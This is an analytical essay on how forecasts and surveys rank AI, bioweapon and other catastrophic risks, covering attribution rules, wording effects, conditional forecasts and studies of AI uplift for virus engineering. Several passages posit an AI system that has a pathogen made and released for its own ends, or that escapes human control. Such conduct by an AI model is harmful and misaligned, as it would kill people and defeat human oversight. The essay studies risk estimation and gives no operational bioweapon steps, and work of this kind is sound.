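The experts' forecasts are weak evidence in this comparison, though. Only 14 biorisk experts took part, eight of them graduate students, and the organisers had recruited some of the tournament's experts for their interest in existential risk. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, so the median of 1% for extinction is in effect one person's forecast, the fourth highest. The superforecasters' figure was about ten times higher before the tournament, so the gap was then much closer to tenfold.

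The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile with each other. They gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did to the largest disasters (3% and 1%), but expected fewer attacks with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median forecast for attacks of that size was zero, both for governments and for other attackers, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 by governments and 0.038 by other attackers. The experts did expect more attacks with over 1,000 deaths by 2050, at 3.4 compared with the superforecasters' two.

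The different end dates may explain some of this, since the questions about attacks stopped at 2050 and the others ran to 2100. Williams also suggests that people may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts of particular routes to disaster, or that the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions left out. Williams gives the example of an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose, and assumes that forecasters would not count an AI system as a "non-state actor".

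### When an AI-assisted pandemic counts as an AI catastrophe

Attribution is the rule for counting an event as caused by AI, by biology or by both. Suppose a forecaster sees a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and divides that 3% among four ways the pandemic could begin. The last three columns show possible rules for calling the pandemic an AI catastrophe.

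| How the pandemic begins | Probability | AI was involved | It needed AI | AI acted without a human attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the pathogen without AI | 0.5% | No | No | No |
| A person uses AI for help they could have found elsewhere | 1% | Yes | No | No |
| A person uses AI for a step they could not have managed otherwise | 1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI system has the pathogen made and released for its own ends | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
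| Total that counts as an AI catastrophe | | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Now suppose that the same forecaster gives 2% to all other AI catastrophes and 4% to nuclear war, and expects at most one catastrophe in total. AI's rank then depends only on which pandemics count as AI catastrophes. If any AI involvement is enough, AI has 4.5% and ranks first. If the pandemic must have needed AI, AI has 3.5% and ranks second, behind nuclear war. If the AI system must have acted without a human attacker, AI has 2.5% and ranks third, behind nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which have 3%.

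The 3% figure for engineered pathogens holds only if a pandemic can count under two headings. If each event counts under only one and AI takes priority, the figure falls to 0.5% under the broadest rule.

The middle two rows cover biological misuse, which totals 2%. All of that counts as an AI catastrophe under the broadest rule, half under the second and none under the narrowest. Biological misuse can also be left out entirely when a list has one item for natural pandemics and another for AI systems that escape human control, because a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus fits neither.

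The wording often leaves it unclear which events count. For its headline forecast, AIRO counts a global catastrophe only if AI was the "proximate cause", a legal term for, roughly, the cause that leads directly to the harm rather than one further back in the chain. A forecaster who applied this strictly might exclude an attack with an AI-designed virus because a person decided to release it, while another might include it because it couldn't have happened without AI. The institute's summary of LEAP's ninth wave describes the larger catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and uses the broader "AI-related" in others. Forecasters named deliberate human weaponization among the causes of the smaller event, so they evidently didn't think a human attacker disqualified it.

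AIRO also has separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents (AI systems pursuing unintended goals). This is better than one general AI category because readers can see a figure for epidemics whatever rule is used to count a catastrophe as AI-caused. A survey could settle most of the remaining doubt by asking for the probability of a human-caused pandemic, and then for the share of those cases in which the attacker would have failed without AI. In the table above, the answers would be 2.5% and 40%, leaving out the case where the AI system acts alone because it has no human attacker.

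### How much of the total risk experts attribute to AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panel about a catastrophe from any cause, again with a threshold of 10% of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The institute then divided each expert's AI figure by their figure for any cause. The median share of catastrophic risk attributed to AI was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

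The panel disagreed about whether it makes sense to separate AI from non-AI catastrophes. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share rejected this argument and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

The first argument is true in a weak sense. By 2100, an attacker, a general or a virologist will probably use AI for something, just as they now use computers. But we don't call every modern war a computer-related catastrophe, and a category that broad wouldn't help anyone decide what to prevent. It is more useful to ask whether the disaster would have happened, or been as large, without AI. By that test, the sceptics have a reasonable case about older dangers such as nuclear war and natural disease.

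The panel's figures hint that most experts don't think rapid progress would mainly lead people to relabel existing dangers as AI dangers. If they did, the AI figure would rise with rapid progress while the total stayed about the same, but the medians show a quite different pattern.

| | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 2% | About 6.7% (implied by the 30% share) | About 4.7 points |
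| No assumption about progress | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| If AI progress is rapid | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The difference is about five points in every row. The typical expert seems to start from a fixed amount of risk from other causes and add AI risk on top. This is weak evidence, because subtracting one median from another is a rough method and the total for slow progress is only an estimate from the published share. The pattern fits the sceptics' view that the older dangers are independent of AI. It doesn't show where biological misuse belongs, because an expert could have counted AI-assisted pandemics in the part that grows with AI progress or in the five points that stay the same.

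### Lists that keep AI and biological hazards apart

General surveys of global risks usually list AI and biological risks separately. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, people from government, business, academia and other fields rated the likely severity of a long list of risks over two years and over ten. They gave no probabilities, and the survey set no threshold for a catastrophe. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list. Infectious diseases ranked 27th over two years. "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" was outside the top ten over ten years, except among respondents under 30, who ranked it tenth.

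An AI-assisted biological attack could belong to any of those three items. The World Economic Forum recognises a similar problem when it explains AI's low position over two years. Respondents may have thought the danger was still distant, or seen AI as part of other risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. In the second case, AI's 30th place understates their concern about it. The same could be true of biological weapons if respondents saw them as part of war or AI, but we can't tell from the ranking whether they did.

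The same respondents also named a single top risk for 2026, and AI came eighth, with 4% of the choices. It came 30th in the two-year severity ranking, which measures something different. When people choose one item from a long list, a small group with a strong worry can lift it into the top ten, while a severity ranking depends on how all the respondents rate it.

A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* made a different choice in its October 2026 list of 17 global threats to health. NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* reports that the list includes AI that helps develop biological weapons under "malicious use of artificial intelligence" and treats "naturally occurring pandemics" as a separate threat. A pandemic engineered without AI seems to have no clear category on the list.

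The AI category is also broad. The commission's description, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, includes ransomware against hospitals and banks, and AI systems that escape human control, which could happen without anyone acting maliciously. The commission lists autonomous nuclear weapons as an example of malicious AI and "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" as a possible cause of nuclear conflict, so one event could count towards both threats.

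The commission measures harm as the total years of healthy life lost until 2100. For most of the threats, the threshold was more than a billion such years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future*. The losses can build up slowly, so smoking and high blood pressure qualify alongside nuclear war. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts the potential loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years, roughly the same as for obesity or natural pandemics.

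A rare disaster and a common disease can reach similar totals on this measure. A 3% chance of losing 8 billion people with an average of 40 healthy years left comes to 9.6 billion years, and obesity could reach the same total through illness and early death over the century. Doctors have a great deal of data on obesity, but no malicious AI event of global magnitude has ever happened, and the forecasters who worked with the commission disagreed widely about the risk of one. The commission says it did not aim to rank the threats, which is sensible when estimates based on such different evidence come out almost equal.

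## How question wording and answer format move the numbers

Two surveys can list the same risks and define a catastrophe the same way, yet get different numbers because their question wording or answer format differs. Sometimes this changes every estimate by a similar factor, which makes the probabilities unreliable but preserves the ranking. The ranking can also change if some estimates shift more than others. Wording and format affect estimates of very unlikely events the most, and many forecasters consider a biological catastrophe very unlikely.

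### Three versions of one extinction question

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of a question about human extinction and assigned them to respondents at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and had the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the first version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years".

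Almost every respondent in 2023 also answered a more general question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
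| 2. Inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 3. AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| General question, "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Each respondent answered one of three versions of the question, and only about a quarter saw the one with the 100-year limit. AI Impacts thinks this has misled some readers into believing that most respondents skipped the subject.

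The second version describes a narrower event than the first. Humanity can't die out through losing control of advanced AI unless AI advances have caused it to die out, so for any one person:

P(extinction through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction through AI)

Someone who answered 5% to the first version and 10% to the second would be contradicting themselves, because the first covers everything in the second plus every other way AI could end humanity, including a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody gave both answers. But random assignment makes the groups similar, so if everyone would have answered both versions consistently, the narrower second version should not have had the higher median, except by chance.

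Chance explains this difference fairly well. The shares of respondents answering at least 10% differ by four percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is nearly five for groups of this size. The medians look further apart because people answer in round numbers. Few write 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or higher. The 2022 round produced the same two medians, though, with about 150 people per version, so there may also be a small real effect. Naming a specific mechanism could make extinction easier to imagine, much as unpacking a category does.

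The gap between the general question and the first version is harder to explain. The general question gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome and lets respondents assume that very capable AI will exist, so it should get higher answers. But its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first version, even though nearly everyone who answered the first version had also answered the general question. Some of them may think that humanity could permanently lose its power without the result being extremely bad. The format probably matters too, because the general question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, while the first version asked about the worst outcome separately.

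If a survey uses one format throughout, an effect like this mostly raises or lowers the estimates for all its risks together. It can change the order when a ranking combines answers in different formats, whether from several surveys or from different parts of one. A risk with its own yes-or-no question will tend to look larger than one that respondents rated by dividing 100% among several risks.

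The word "disempowerment" may affect the ranking even when the answer format stays the same. AI Impacts included it to cover outcomes that effectively end humanity's role even if some people survive, but concedes that it may bring to mind different causes than "extinction" does. A pandemic could kill everyone but would be unlikely to permanently disempower any survivors, whereas a dictatorship or an uncontrolled AI system could do that without killing most people. Adding the word therefore makes the question cover more of the outcomes that dictatorship or AI could cause, but few more that biological weapons could.

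Some wording changes have no measurable effect. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and showed half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems. Both groups gave about the same answers.

### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, described in the tournament's main report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, and they first gave the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn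 becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The medians for AI and for all causes both fell by a factor of more than half a million, but their ratio changed little. AI's median was 40% of the all-causes median in the first format and 50% in the second. This hints that format can greatly distort the size of estimates while leaving their proportions roughly intact. The evidence is weak because the risk from all causes includes the risk from AI. A proper test for rankings would compare separate risks, such as AI and engineered pathogens, in both formats.

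The institute also changed two things at once, so the drop could come from writing odds instead of percentages, or from the examples, which prompt people to compare the likelihood of extinction with that of a baby becoming president. Testing four groups, with each format shown both with and without the examples, would separate the two effects.

It's unclear which answers are closer to what these people believed. Williams reports that the public's median year for human extinction was 2500. If the risk were the same every year and the chance of extinction by 2500 were 50%, the chance by 2100 would be about 11%, which is much closer to 5% than to 1 in 15 million. But their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, which the world would reach in about 70 years at today's 130 million births a year, four centuries before the extinction date they gave. Most of them had probably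 never thought about these numbers and gave whatever seemed reasonable for each question.

Experts and superforecasters may be less easily moved. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody has reported a test on either group. The effect could also be thousands of times weaker among experts and still matter, since even a tenfold drop would turn a 3% risk into a 0.3% one. The institute seems to regard the problem as open. Its *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better ways to elicit low-probability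 forecasts among five topics for further research.

### Why 1% feels like the smallest possible answer

AI Impacts has responded to the worry that respondents who write 5% really mean something tiny. It argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels they should enter a whole number, would probably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. It adds that it would be strange if the people who wrote 5% were confused while the many who wrote 20% or 50% meant what they wrote. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice such a mistake, gave similar or slightly higher numbers. The dramatic effect among college graduates has appeared only once, as far as AI Impacts knows.

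These are good arguments for the headline figure on extinction from AI, but they help much less with rarer risks. AI Impacts says in a footnote that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. Changing those answers would hardly affect a median of 5%, but they would be most of the data for a risk that most people put below 1%.

People who are used to whole percentages can misstate rare risks because they have no option between 0% and 1%. The superforecasters in the XPT gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. On a form that accepts only whole numbers, they would have had to enter either 0% or 1%, which is a hundred times their estimate. Rounding has little effect on estimates of likelier risks, such as those around 8%.

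Rounding can reverse the order of two risks in a group's combined answers, even though it can at most create ties in a single respondent's answers. In an invented example, ten experts rate two risks, and none is willing to write 0% or a decimal, so every answer below 1% becomes 1%.

| | What the experts believe | True mean | Mean of the written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | All ten: 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
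| Risk B | Nine: 0.01%; one: 3% | 0.31% | 1.2% |

Going by the experts' real beliefs, risk A is about twice as likely as risk B. But B ranks first in the survey because the floor on answers added 0.4 points to each answer about A and almost a full point to nine of the ten answers about B.

Multiple-choice bands can hide even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event where a speaker argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Its seven options ran from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)". Bands this wide are reasonable for finding out whether the event changed anyone's mind, but they would be useless for ranking catastrophes. The XPT superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe from nuclear weapons, AI, natural pathogens and engineered pathogens ranged from 0.8% to 4%, so all four would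 fall in the lowest band.

Research on how people read probabilities suggests that surveys should use a fixed denominator rather than ask for "1 in X". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as "5 in every 100" when a percentage would need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A respondent who made that mistake while filling in X would rank the risks backwards. Asking in how many of 100,000 possible futures each event happens would avoid this problem and leave room for small answers. The paper's advice concerns people reading probabilities, though, and people producing estimates may behave differently.

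### Forecasts that assume something first

Two experts may give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what would happen if it improved quickly. A conditional forecast removes the first disagreement by asking both to assume rapid progress. Superforecasters in the XPT more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 when asked to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, which suggests that much of their optimism came from doubting that such AI would arrive so soon.

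To get from conditional answers to an overall probability, we also need the probability of each assumption. With three speeds of AI progress, the chance of a catastrophe *C* is:

P(*C*) = P(*C* | slow) P(slow) + P(*C* | moderate) P(moderate) + P(*C* | rapid) P(rapid)

LEAP seemed to supply those weights. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that its experts gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, leaving 49% for the moderate scenario. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, for example in the post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that the panel had answered a different question. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality.

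A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", while another sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes on average, but the first thinks it has no chance of being the panel's main choice and the second gives it a 23% chance. The panel also only had to choose the scenario closest to what happened, so "rapid" could win the vote without most of its details coming true.

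The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The description is now correct, but the experts' own probabilities for the scenario can't be recovered from their answers. The format had a sensible purpose, since no instrument can measure which scenario the world most resembles, while a forecast of a vote can be checked against the result. But readers naturally mistook that forecast for the probability of the scenario itself.

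The size of the error depends on how the experts would have answered the simpler question. LEAP's later median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If we suppose 4% for moderate progress, the original weights give an overall chance of 4.8%. Weights of 10% for slow, 30% for moderate and 60% for rapid would give 7.4%. (Combining medians like this is only a rough guide, and the panel's membership and opinions may have changed between the two surveys.)

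Assumptions about AI progress can easily change the order of risks, because they raise some risks and barely affect others. In LEAP's figures, the risk from AI was lower than that from everything else under slow progress and higher under rapid progress. The risk of biological misuse should also rise as AI systems improve, though perhaps not as fast as the risk from systems acting on their own. The risk of natural pandemics should hardly change. A ranking that takes its AI figure from the rapid scenario and its other figures from unconditional questions would raise AI relative to the other risks in a way no respondent intended.

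### How far ahead the question looks

The 100-year limit made a modest difference in ESPAI. The share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more was 41% with the limit and 47% without it, although the median was 5% either way. Unlike the result for loss of control, this difference is logically consistent, because extinction within a century can't be more likely than extinction at any time.

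A shorter horizon lowers every probability, but it lowers the probabilities of distant dangers most. Suppose that biological misuse has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year from 2027, while uncontrolled AI has no chance before 2041 and a 0.3% chance every year from then on. Experts who held these views would rank biological misuse higher if a survey asked about the period to 2040, but uncontrolled AI higher if it asked about the period to 2100.

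| Chance of at least one catastrophe | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2047 | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Uncontrolled AI | 0% | 2.1% | 16.5% |

Biological misuse ranks first in any survey whose time horizon falls before the end of 2047, and second in any with a later horizon. The Delphi study looks only five years ahead, so it should rank existing dangers higher. Similarly, the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI much higher over ten years than over two.

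Asking for a date instead of a probability also changes the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the chance reached 50% after 34 years in the first format and after 17 years in the second. They say in their preprint that they don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

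The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" mattered even more. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date should be at most slightly later than the first. Other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap, since only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs.

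These milestones matter for risk forecasts with a deadline. An expert who expects very capable AI in 2047 has more than fifty years of danger from it to consider before 2100, while one who expects it in 2116 has none. Dangers that require such AI would rank much lower for the second expert, but a virus made with the help of an ordinary AI assistant could keep its place.

### The researchers who didn't answer

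Respondents may also differ from the people who ignored the invitation. AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal, citing Hamilton (2003), who found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Still, the respondents who put the chance of extinction at 5% or more could be as few as 7.5% of the people invited. If everyone else invited would have answered 0%, the median for the whole group would be zero.

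AI Impacts has several reasons to think that nothing so extreme happened. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Even if the few who dropped out later or skipped the extinction questions were the least worried, the medians would still be 5%. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with strong prior interest in AI risk can't be the cause of the headline figure.

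This doesn't rule out the opposite problem, that dismissive researchers stayed away. In 2024 the team asked people who declined the survey to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including attention shifting to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to show how common this motive is, but non-response like this could change how risks rank as well as the overall level of concern. If researchers who care most about discrimination or inequality avoid surveys that ask about extinction, those problems will rank too low.

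A more basic objection is that the respondents are only guessing. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people treat a number as more valid than a verbal judgment even when no sound method produced it. AI Impacts replies that policy already relies on guesses about the future, usually unstated ones, and that the survey at least disproves the claim that nobody working in AI is worried. It adds that the numbers are rough and that people should analyse the dangers more carefully rather than act on the exact figures. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but it gives little support to ranking a risk with a median of 5% above one with 3%, when a different format might have changed either number by more than the gap between them.

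## What specialists estimate when asked about biological misuse alone

When researchers ask biosecurity specialists only about deadly epidemics, most give a low probability for any single year, but a several times higher probability if AI systems become good enough at virology. These questions avoid the main problem with the broader surveys, which is that respondents may be thinking of cyberattacks. The estimates still depend on guesses about how much AI helps people in a laboratory, and researchers have since checked two of those guesses. AI models matched top virologists on a difficult test years earlier than most forecasters expected, but they helped novices in a real laboratory much less than expected.

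### The risk of an epidemic in 2028

Williams and colleagues surveyed their 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, between December 2024 and February 2025. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no assumption about AI and then supposing that tests in early 2026 had shown that the models had a particular ability. Some of the specialists' medians are below.

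| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. This is a little surprising, because superforecasters had given much lower figures than biorisk experts for the worst engineered pandemics in the XPT. The lower threshold may explain the similarity, since the two groups in the XPT also disagreed less about smaller disasters.

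In the second and third rows, the specialists gave a slightly lower risk when told to assume that AI already helps half of non-experts make viruses than when told to assume that it matches top virologists on a written test. This is odd, because a high test score is worrying mainly because it might mean that AI can help people make viruses. The specialists may have thought that a model equal to top virologists would also help skilled attackers, who could attempt something worse than influenza. The difference is also small enough to be chance. They seem to have treated both assumptions as a general sign that AI had become dangerous, and raised their estimates to roughly the same level.

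The 0.3% and 1.5% estimates both include attacks without AI and laboratory accidents, so neither measures biological misuse of AI alone. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is closer to AI's contribution, but a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably have improved quickly at everything else too, including designing vaccines and tracking new diseases, and respondents may have allowed for that.

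The safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase, taking the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. They include keeping the most capable models closed, so that outsiders cannot download and alter them, and defending those models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast applies only if all of these measures are in place, so a country that screens DNA orders while developers elsewhere publish capable models for anyone to download would get less protection.

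### How far the forecasters disagree

The specialists probably disagreed more than the medians suggest. The best evidence on the spread comes from a later survey, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question. This time the outbreak also counted if it did $1 trillion of damage, and the definition of "human-caused" explicitly included accidents. The median was again 0.3% for 2028, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less, equivalent to at most one such outbreak every 20,000 years, and another quarter answered 1% or more, equivalent to at least one a century.

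### From one year to five

The Delphi study looked five years ahead, so it is tempting to convert the annual forecasts to the same period. If the annual risk *p* stays constant and each year is independent, the chance of at least one epidemic in five years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

An annual risk of 0.3% compounds to about 1.5% over five years, and an annual risk of 1.5% compounds to about 7.3%. The Delphi panel's tail probability for weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, which might suggest that biology makes up between a fourteenth and a third of that category.

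The numbers can't be compared because they describe different events. An epidemic that kills 200,000 people counts in Williams and colleagues' forecast but falls below the Delphi study's physical threshold of more than a million deaths. It could still qualify as a catastrophe in the Delphi study because it could easily cost over $100 billion. Laboratory accidents count in the epidemic forecast but not in a category for using AI as a weapon. We can't tell how much these differences offset each other.

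The Delphi figure is also a mean, while 0.3% and 1.5% are medians, and the two panels had different backgrounds. The conversion is doubtful too, because the specialists forecast a single year and AI systems are improving too fast for the risk to be likely to stay constant. If the risk started at 0.3% and rose in equal steps to 1.5% over five years, the total would be about 4.4%, far from either converted figure.

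A proper comparison would require one group of people to estimate both the probability of an AI-enabled biological attack that kills more than a million people by 2030 and the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any weapon or cyberattack. No survey described so far has collected both estimates.

### From a capability test to expected deaths

A survey respondent can give a number without explaining it, so nobody can tell which of their assumptions matters most. Righetti (2025), then at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, tried to make the assumptions visible in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His model covers "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves out governments, larger organisations and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person.

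The model breaks such an attack into stages. Its first inputs are the number of people with a given level of education, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, how often the authorities or other obstacles would stop them, and how many would try in a given year. The last two inputs are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it did. Righetti estimated the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

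He then changed the inputs to represent AI that has crossed two thresholds. The first is raising the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, as measured in a randomised trial. The second is helping people produce attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. The brackets in the table show 90% ranges.

| | Today | With both AI thresholds crossed |
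|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% (10% to 40%) | 20% (10% to 40%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

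Dividing the model's annual chance of an epidemic by 20% gives its rate of attacks, including those that don't spread. That rate is about one every 130 years today and one every 19 years with the AI. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the additional people are not specialists, and Righetti thinks a given non-specialist is much less likely to try than somebody with a doctorate in laboratory biology. He does assume that the AI would double the rate at which non-specialists try, which a laboratory trial couldn't test because it has nothing to do with laboratory skill.

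The inputs in the table don't multiply exactly to the outputs. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths, but the table gives 2,000. The outputs come from simulations that draw each input from a range, and the median result can differ from the product of the central inputs. The last row gives these medians, but expected harm is a mean, and in a range as lopsided as 146 to 35,000 the mean is far above the median. If the distribution is lognormal, a common assumption for quantities that could vary by several orders of magnitude, the mean is about 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with the AI.

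Righetti also modelled AI that helps people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic. Adding that ability raised the central estimate to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to nearly a million. These figures assume no further safeguards, which Righetti thinks could lower the risk significantly.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were an annual chance of 0.1% today (2,000 expected deaths) and 0.6% with both thresholds crossed (8,000 expected deaths). Their agreement with the model is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's report and may have adjusted from his numbers. The model is also not fully independent of the survey by Williams and colleagues, since Righetti worked on that study too and the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run his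 own.

His published results also come in two versions. The full report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and about 12,000 additional deaths a year, which it values at $100 billion. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web summary of the same work, gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 additional deaths a year and $120 billion in damage. The web summary has fewer deaths but more damage, or $12 million per death instead of about $8 million. GovAI doesn't specify which version is newer. The differences are trivial compared with the ranges in the table, but anyone who quotes the model should name the version.

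### The virology test that AI passed early

The 1.5% forecast depended on AI matching a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about why an experiment has failed and how to fix it. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, gave three dozen leading experts the parts that suited their expertise. They averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

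Most of the forecasters didn't expect AI to outscore the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and Williams et al. found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team, more than five years earlier than most had forecast. By then, AI probably also performed strongly on long written questions about biological threats, another of the study's thresholds.

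The specialists gave 1.5% as the annual risk if AI passed the test, but that may not be their estimate now that it has. AI may be improving faster than they expected, in which case they should worry more. Or the test may be easier for a language model than they thought, in which case passing it is less alarming than they assumed when they gave the 1.5%.

The later survey's 77 respondents answered in August 2025 or later, at least four months after the o3 result, and their median for 2028 was still 0.3%. If they had known that AI had passed the test and agreed with the earlier panel about what that implied, their median should have been about 1.5%. They were mostly or entirely different people, and some may not have heard about the result, but it would still be a mistake to present 1.5% as the current view of specialists.

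### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with no training could use AI to do the laboratory work, which a written test cannot show. The team, most of it from the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. A random half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

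The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. For safety, the virus was one that cannot reproduce on its own. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. The table combines the main result with the task-by-task figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

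| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
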